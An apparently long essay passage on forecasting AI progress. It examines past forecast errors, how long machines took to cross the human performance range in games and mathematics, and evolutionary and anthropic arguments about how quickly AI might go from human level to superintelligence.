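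A Google model set the record on the day of the deadline, so the error would have looked much smaller if the company had published a day later. But a separate team of forecasters with a good track record had also been too cautious, giving only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent for 2026. The original forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but overestimated it on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate tampering.

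AI's progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, was a larger surprise. A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-level result by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and a year later several had perfect scores.

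These forecasters were too optimistic about another technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that it cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Accuracy on these short-run questions also had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so a good record over three years does not show whom to believe about superintelligence.

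Later forecasts of benchmark scores came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the results at the end of that year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
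| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these people already expected AI to advance quickly, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. They made their largest proportional error on revenue, the only measure in the table that isn't a test score.

Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026 and scored them in August. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, a kind of task that *If Anyone Builds It* had listed in July 2025 as one AI struggled with. But no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra warns that she chose many of the tasks because they were easy to specify, which also makes them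 easier for AI.

### Armstrong and Sotala's review

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and in 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time spans were similar to those of the rest. They also tested the joke that researchers predict AI just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

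Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get neither advantage. They also noted that people can schedule steady work fairly well, but not work that depends on new insight, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The review's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* showed that the spreadsheet column supposed to mark experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Some people, including I. J. Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the data by profession. Of the predictions by researchers working on general AI, 54 percent fell 10 to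 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people outside AI and futurism. Predictions therefore do differ by profession, perhaps because optimists choose to work on general AI. The review's findings of wide disagreement and failed dates do not depend on the faulty column.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. Alan Turing described its cause in 1947, in a passage that the futurist Ray Kurzweil quotes. Turing wrote that we have little temptation to see intelligence in a thing if we can explain and predict its behaviour. For example, early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human thought, but after Deep Blue, people called chess mere calculation.

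Such revisions can be reasonable. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it did refute the early belief. People may also need to see a better machine before they can tell what the last one lacked. Second Thoughts compares AI to computer-animated films, in which each year's scenes looked real until the next year's showed hair or shadows moving properly.

The AI effect can make the first leap look either harder or easier in hindsight than it was. Suppose a researcher in 1960 lists ten abilities that general AI must have. Each time machines master one, the researcher's successors cross it off and add another, so after sixty years the list still has ten entries. Someone who looks only at the current list will conclude that the field has made no progress and that the first leap is enormous. The crossed-off entries now seem like routine computing, so someone who looks at those will conclude that the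 first leap was easy and that all the real difficulty lies ahead. Avoiding both errors requires keeping the original list, along with how difficult people thought each entry was before anyone had solved it.

### Errors in both directions

Simon predicted that machines would reach a goal within twenty years, and they have not reached it after sixty-six, so he was off by a factor of more than three. The MATH forecasters expected a score to take almost four years, and it took about ten months, an error of more than a factor of four in the other direction. Errors of that size would turn an estimate of ten years for the second leap into a range from about two years to more than thirty. These are two of the worst misses, so the range is only an illustration, but it shows how unreliable a single date is. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous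 AI predictions*, likewise call for greater uncertainty in all types of AI prediction.

One could object that the errors do have a pattern, since forecasters predicted general AI too early and test scores too late. The step to superintelligence resembles general AI more than a test score, so forecasters should move their predictions of it later. AI Impacts gives this view some support by pointing out that people with optimistic forecasts are more likely to enter the field and to publish.

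That is a reason to discount published forecasts by enthusiasts, but not to push every estimate later. Respondents to the 1972 survey, which did not depend on who chose to publish, tended to give late dates. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier from one recent survey to the next. The record therefore justifies a wider range of estimates for the second leap, but no general shift towards earlier or later dates. It also does not directly test forecasts of how long the second leap will take, because they cannot be checked until the first is over.

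## How long machines took to pass from beginner to best human

Machines have already overtaken people at many individual tasks, and the dates when this happened are evidence that does not depend on forecasts. The human range at a task runs from a human beginner to the best human. A general AI about as capable as a typical person would start inside that range, so the first part of the second leap is climbing the rest of it.

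### Yudkowsky's argument for a fast crossing

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they only deal with other people. They picture a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He called the gap between the two humans tiny because their brains have the same parts and differ at most by small genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design.

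He also thought Einstein was far from the best possible physicist. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over shares of the meat, and people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. When he showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

The essay is about distance, but other writers drew a conclusion about speed. Bostrom wrote that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station", as quoted in Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019). In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander wrote that an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. This conclusion assumes that a small difference in brain design takes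 little engineering work to reproduce, and that the work takes little time. Either assumption could be false even if Yudkowsky is right about brains.

Alexander once thought that Go confirmed the argument, but the six-month rise of Go programs from professional to champion level covers only the top of the human range. In 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on even terms, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

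### Records from games and image recognition

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to measure how long machines took to go from beginner to best human. Katja Grace compiled the figures for board games, and her colleague Rick Korzekwa compiled those for the video game StarCraft and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

| Task | Start | End | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
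| Chess | Beginner (Elo about 800), 1957 | Above the best human (Elo 2902), 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | Over 33 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

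In all three board games, programs reached beginner level much faster than they went from there to the top. The first complete chess program, in 1957, apparently played like a beginner. Image recognition showed the opposite pattern. Machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. Poker resembles the board games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates better-than-average play at limit hold'em, a common form of the game, to 1997 and unbeatable play to 2015, 18 years later. The 1997 date is uncertain because developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

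### Where the dates come from

The starting date for chess comes from a graph in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, whose source AI Impacts could not find (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950, seven years before the first complete chess program. Grace chose 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings and the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. She did not use Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, because one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. With 1997 as the end date, the crossing takes 40 years. Starting from an average player, rated about 1500, would shorten it further, but the early ratings are too poor to show by how much.

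*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace used two results from 2017 to estimate when programs reached the level of the best human. In May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. This assumes that strength against another program carries over to games against people.

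The draughts figures come mostly from Wikipedia, where Grace found several discrepancies. Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television in 1956. IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats as weak evidence of the program's skill. In 1962 the program beat a man who became Connecticut champion four years later. The end date rests on six drawn games in 1994 between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

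Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who ranked about 13th on that year's circuit. AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II, so the timeline combines two different games. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could act faster and more accurately than any person, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) mostly agrees. In 2019, AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players on the game's European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That group has about 135 players, so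 AlphaStar had still not clearly passed the best of them.

In the ImageNet test, a person or program makes five guesses at what a picture shows and succeeds if one of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five people, made up of the researchers and a few friends, whose median error rate was 19 percent. Its best-human level is the 5.1 percent error rate of the better of two people who had trained for the test. AlexNet reached 15.3 percent in 2012, and another network reached 4.5 percent in 2015. Nobody labels pictures competitively, so the best possible human score is unknown. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 percent as average human performance and requires half that error rate for superhuman performance, which moves the end date to 2017. It also reports that about 6 percent of the official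 labels are wrong, which makes the 0.6-point gap between the 2015 network and the better trained person hard to interpret.

Better data could change the board-game dates by several years, but the progress from beginner to best human would still be slow. The ImageNet figure is less certain because it depends on one trained person's results.

### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Mathematics is a broader test than any game, and its early milestones are recent enough to date reliably. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that one of its systems had solved 55 percent of a set of primary-school word problems. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent on the same problems.

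| Date | Level reached | Years since October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Close to children aged 9 to 12 on word problems | 0 |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 3.8 |
| May 2026 | First fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture | 4.6 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems | 4.9 |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of open problems in one release | 5.0 |
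| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis and the matrix multiplication exponent | 5.1 |

Machines went from roughly the level of a schoolchild to beyond the best mathematicians at finding proofs in about five years, a tenth of the time that chess took. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that only a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. The last part was the quickest, with only sixteen months between the Olympiad gold medals and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

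Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the Riemann proof with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it proves the right statement. The matrix multiplication exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Researchers had long conjectured that it was 2. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October, and on 24 November released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

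Human experts guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, so it is not a clean case of a machine outdoing people by itself. The October results are a better example because most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Using October instead of November as the date when machines reached the level of the best humans shortens the passage from beginner by only a few weeks.

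It matters more which parts of a mathematician's work the passage from beginner to best human covers. Besides solving problems, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and explain why an answer is true. Alpöge released no readable paper, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. People understood the matrix multiplication result faster. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) in the same month that OpenAI's method appeared.

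Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long machines would take to go from the apparent level of the village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that the progress so far had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Machines took about as long in mathematics. That is far longer than the single day in Alexander's example but far shorter than one would expect from the board-game records.

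### Why crossings can be slow

If human brains are so alike, it is puzzling that machines took decades to get from the level of the worst chess players to that of the best. In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Grace attributes the differences between people to harmful mutations. Every generation adds new mutations and natural selection removes some of the old, so a population always carries some, and people's abilities vary no matter how hard it is to build a better brain. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design. Runners likewise have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

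This undermines the inference that similar brains must perform similarly, but it doesn't predict how long a machine will take to go from beginner to best human. An engineer who copied the undamaged human design would start near the top of the human range. Chess programs work differently from brains, so they gained nothing from that design and had to improve through every level. Alexander liked the explanation but thought it left too much out, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems far larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein.

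Human skill also varies with practice. Barnett points out that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, has played for several hours a day since he was five. Most of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner may therefore reflect training, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing brains. Barnett would rather compare how quickly people and machines learn. On that measure, AlphaGo was well behind Lee Sedol even when it beat him, because it needed about a hundred million games to reach his level and he had played about 50,000.

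Alexander also considered whether brains are badly suited to chess. He imagined a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second. If people play chess in a similarly indirect way, beginners use almost none of their brain's power, and a very simple program can match them. The best players would use much more of that power, so a program would still have far to go to match them. ImageNet fits this idea, since brains evolved to see and machines crossed the range from beginner to best human in three years. But driving also relies on evolved abilities, and Alexander noted in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst drivers and the best. Mathematics is a second counterexample, because it is at least as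 unnatural for a brain as chess and machines crossed the range in five years.

Alexander's most radical suggestion was that the human range really is wide. On an invented scale, he gave mice a score of 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached chimpanzee level after five years and continued at the same rate would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level. Grace collected some evidence for wide variation. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

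Machines went from beginner to best human quickly in mathematics, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively. The distance may be large and the machines may have covered it quickly, in which case progress within the range would be fast in the sense that matters for the second leap. Alexander himself considered that if evolution stretched human intelligence so far in so little time, intelligence may be like a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He noted that this did not match the AI of 2017, when every improvement to a chess program took a lot of work.

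His remaining explanation is that machines are jagged, so their average ability can fall within the human range even when few of their individual skills do. Self-driving cars judged distances better than people but handled ice worse. For years after Deep Blue, human players could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and teams of people and computers beat either alone. The mathematics record favours this explanation. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, by Leech and colleagues' count (Williams counts 706 results). By the lower count, a system that settled problems of the highest theoretical interest made no publishable progress on more than 90 percent of those it tried. No human mathematician has such a mix of successes and failures, and it is hard to say when such a system reached the level of an average professional.

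Uneven skills also explain how a crossing can be slow for a long time and then end quickly. A machine with one serious weakness cannot finish tasks that require the skill it lacks, however good its other skills become. Once the weakness disappears, the machine can suddenly do much harder work. If this happened in mathematics, the length of a crossing depends mostly on the slowest skill, and we can learn little about it from brains.

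### Why crossing times do not measure the second leap

The recorded tasks are not a fair sample. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only five cases, four of them games and the fifth the diagnosis of an eye disease. People also tend to compare themselves with machines only while the contest is close. One of Alexander's readers remarked that nobody holds contests between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets. Machines passed people at arithmetic so easily that it hardly seems to count as a crossing, and leaving out such cases makes crossings look slower than they are.

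The table is also biased in the other direction, because it includes a task only once machines have matched the best humans. The tasks that are taking machines longest are therefore missing. *The range of human intelligence* cites a robotics researcher's estimate that twenty years of work on robotic grasping had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level. How much calendar time the first half of the second leap takes might depend on such tasks.

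The resources behind each crossing also grew, but at different rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which amounts to a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings, over the five years of work on mathematics. For chess, computing power per dollar growing by a factor of 1.5 a year gives about 29 doublings in 49 years. Mathematics therefore took a tenth of the time but more than half as many doublings. Counting better chess software would add to the 29 and widen the difference in doublings, but much of the difference in calendar time comes from faster growth in resources.

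General AI might also gain more from each doubling than chess programs did. AI Impacts estimated that a chess program gains 30 to 60 rating points when its hardware doubles, so the 2,100 points between a beginner and the best human would take 35 to 70 doublings from hardware alone. Grace then made a rough estimate for brains:

- Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations.
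- The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so such a brain should be about two standard deviations more intelligent.
- If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess performance, that is worth about 300 rating points.

At 300 points per doubling, going from beginner to best human would take only seven doublings. The calculation extrapolates a pattern found among ordinary people to brains twice the normal size, and Grace herself called its correlations problematic. Still, it shows that progress in chess may have been slow because of how chess programs work, a limitation that general AI may not share.

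Every program in the first table was also narrow. Stafford observes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess engines have been superhuman for decades and that a phone app now plays at grandmaster level, but a better chess engine is no better at anything else. AI Impacts argued that combining many narrow skills would not make overall progress much faster if each crosses the human range at a different time. Suppose that a job needs ten skills, that each takes five years to cross, and that machines begin a new one every three years. The last crossing ends 32 years after the first began. A system that improves at all ten together would need only five years. The mathematics models are more general than a chess engine, but their record covers only one subject, so we can't infer from it which of these patterns the rest of human work will follow.

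The table also stops at the best human, while the second leap continues far beyond. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on the way up and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best one reached 3558, so they did not slow down after passing people. Against that program, Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 could expect about two points from a hundred games. Draughts had much less room above the best human. In 2007, thirteen years after Chinook drew with Tinsley, researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Neither game shows whether medicine, law or running a company has as much room above the best human as chess, or as little as draughts.

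## What the evolution of human intelligence suggests

Chess and Go programs were narrow, so their track records are weak evidence about how a general intelligence improves. The evolution of the human brain is one case of a general intelligence developing from simpler ones.

Animals have had nervous systems for well over half a billion years. The human line separated from the chimpanzee's six or seven million years ago, roughly the last 1 percent of that time. Since then, brain size on the human line has roughly tripled, and our species has developed science and industry. Many people draw a conclusion about AI from these facts, in three steps:

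- Evolution took almost all of the time to produce a brain like a chimpanzee's, and very little to get from there to ours.
- That small change brought an enormous gain in ability, so small improvements near the human level have high returns.
- If AI developers face a similar problem, most of their work lies below the human level, and the first leap is the larger one.

Taken literally, the proportions imply that if the first 99 percent of the work took AI researchers seventy years, the last 1 percent would take about eight months. But that last 1 percent only brings AI to the human level. Applying the argument to the step from there to superintelligence also requires assuming that returns stay high above the human level.

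### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines how much a mind gains from more computing power or a better design, and whether the gains shrink as it improves. Human evolution did not follow the rule that each equal gain in ability requires multiplying the hardware, which some people cite to argue that superintelligence is out of reach. Our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, rather than a hundred times. The step from *Homo erectus*, an ancestor of 1.8 million years ago, to modern humans also did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

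Yudkowsky's main evidence is that the brain grew even though it uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for other organs, just as a person whose rooms are bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Brains in the human lineage grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky concludes that returns did not fall sharply, but he admits that we can infer very little from this about how large they were.

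He also uses a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s in a population of N, then:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

expected time to spread = 2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a tenth of the advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable as it grew more sophisticated, its evolution would have almost stopped.

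Evolutionary time, like calendar time in AI, is an unreliable measure of how much effort a step took. Once our ancestors competed mainly through their brains, selection for intelligence probably became much stronger, so a million years could have changed their brains more than the same period changed those of mice. Yudkowsky accepts that the difference between *Homo erectus* and us could therefore be larger than the short time separating us suggests.

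The argument also assumes that the stages that were hard for evolution are hard for engineers. Yudkowsky imagines engineers taking eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans. This would astonish him, because the two species' brains share nearly all their parts. If it happened, he would conclude that the engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, as they had already done with chess players. Something similar has happened since 2013 with language models, which learned from human writing and could prove difficult theorems before robots could reliably make coffee in a real kitchen. Evolution's timetable is weaker evidence about such systems than about an AI that acquires its abilities in the order that animals did.

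### A single learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from an AI that works more like a brain. Byrnes, who researches the safety of such systems, argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which start out random and learn everything from vision to mathematics. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

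If Byrnes is right, almost all the difficulty is in the first leap. He guesses that once a brain-like AI can do anything impressive, superintelligence will take at most 30 more person-years of research and two years of calendar time. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, where the same progress takes millions of person-years. He compares his forecast to the development of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more than extra training. He also argues that the second leap would be slow only if some specific obstacle allowed impressive results but still prevented superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of such an obstacle.

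A short algorithm can be hard to find, and after decades of research neuroscientists still do not know how the cortex works. Byrnes agrees, and compares the problem to finding an elegant proof in mathematics, which may take a very long time. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote. His forecast also depends on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent.

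Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson from biology in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Evolution produced many different brains over hundreds of millions of years, with similar solutions appearing in distantly related animals, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. Cannell infers that a radically better design is probably not within easy reach. He also thinks the brain is close to the best available compromise between speed, size and energy use. He is arguing against the idea that AI could become vastly more intelligent within hours or days, so his argument does not rule out a second leap that takes years and uses much more hardware.

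### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has another explanation for the sudden rise of humans, which Richard Ngo quotes and criticises in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the ability to pass on knowledge, so it could have missed simple improvements in these abilities. Natural selection does not favour skills that will matter only many generations later, and individuals gain little from knowledge that benefits their whole group.

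Suppose a breeder selects dogs for their coats for a hundred generations and then starts selecting for speed. The dogs quickly get faster, because the breeder had ignored speed until then. Their early progress does not show that speed will remain easy to improve. AI developers, by contrast, have wanted useful systems all along. If a simple change could make a weak AI far more useful, someone would probably have made it early, and progress would look gradual. On this account, the jump from ape to human is no reason to expect a similar one from general AI to superintelligence.

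Ngo finds the reply plausible but far from fully convincing. He suggests three possible reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced language and teaching, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Such skills may be of little use without human-level reasoning and social ability (40 percent).
- Selection may not have favoured them directly, as Christiano believes (45 percent).
- They may be too complex for an animal with a chimpanzee's other abilities (15 percent).

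If usefulness or complexity was the obstacle, AI could also improve suddenly when it gains the abilities that other abilities depend on, even if its developers always aim for usefulness.

Engineers also miss simple ideas. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo gives only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He adds that developers may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow, which would repeat evolution's oversight. Developers' recent focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, fits this concern.

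### The contribution of culture

The comparison with chimpanzees can also overstate how much the individual brain contributed to human achievements. People with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of the past 300,000 years. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and industry less than 300 years ago. Some genetic change continued in that time, but accumulated knowledge is a much better explanation for the difference between a Stone Age camp and a modern city. No one who grew up without other people's knowledge could have invented the steam engine.

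Yudkowsky examines this objection through a debate. The more our achievements owe to writing and large populations, the less they owe to any one brain. Someone defending the brain's importance can answer that chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly to one another. Both brains and culture are therefore necessary. But gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. If so, a machine more intelligent than us could not repeat that gain.

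Small changes in individuals can have large effects near such a threshold. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills from one another. If each learner succeeds 90 percent of the time, a chain of learners lasts ten attempts on average, including the one that fails. At 95 percent, it lasts twenty. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long a skill survives, and a modest change in the brain could greatly change what the species knows.

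The same calculation suggests that gains can continue after the threshold. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the chain ten times as long. Computers copy files almost perfectly, but we cannot duplicate an expert or transfer a complete skill between brains, so Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold. He also considers that the first 1 percent may bring most of the benefit, and that perfect sharing may add comparatively little. The printing press is evidence against this, because it brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write.

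Language models start with much of humanity's written knowledge, so they already have a large part of what culture gave us. That gain helped with the first leap, but it cannot be repeated. To go further, AI systems must add knowledge of their own, as they did with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

### The selection effect

These arguments treat the history of life on Earth as a fair sample of how intelligence develops. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) questions that assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks the question will find that it evolved on their own planet. We therefore can't infer the odds from our own case, just as we couldn't infer the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners.

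Philosophers disagree about which rule to use when reasoning from our own existence, and the conclusions depend on the rule. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were a random member of a group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

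Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people learns that their room number is 10 or lower.

- Under SSA, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Everyone has a low room number after heads, but only 1 percent do after tails.
- Under SIA, tails was 100 times as likely before the person saw the number, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

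The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that would produce far more observers like us. Someone who starts out undecided should conclude that easy evolution is 10^1000 times as likely as extremely hard evolution. Even other evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

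Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence alone does not tell us whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so we need other evidence. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved similar abilities independently. Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, however hard it is to evolve. They would not necessarily find it on other branches, so these cases are evidence that this level of intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. No other species is known to have independently evolved human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

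### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable, so only very lucky planets would complete them all.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the consequence with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick, so almost everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the times are 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The three longest times are similar, even though the average times for the three hardest locks range from 1 to 100 hours, because a person can succeed only by opening every hard lock unusually fast. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take a successful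 person only 12 to 18 minutes.

Hard steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced on the planets that complete them. If a planet is habitable for T years and there are n hard steps, the formula in Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, is:

expected time of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

With four steps and 5.7 billion habitable years, the steps should come after about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, close to the expected time of the last step. Candidates for the earlier steps include the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

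In this example, the chance that one hard step follows another within six million years is about 0.4 percent, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred after our line split from the chimpanzee's. Even one would matter a great deal for the argument from evolution, because if humans arose through an extremely lucky accident, the short time it took does not show that the change was easy.

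Yudkowsky thinks the interval from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to be a plausible hard step. Watson counts the difference between humans and our close animal relatives as an unlikely step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. On his view, the step took hundreds of millions of years, which is a reasonable length for a hard step. They disagree partly about whether the change could only begin from an ape-like ancestor.

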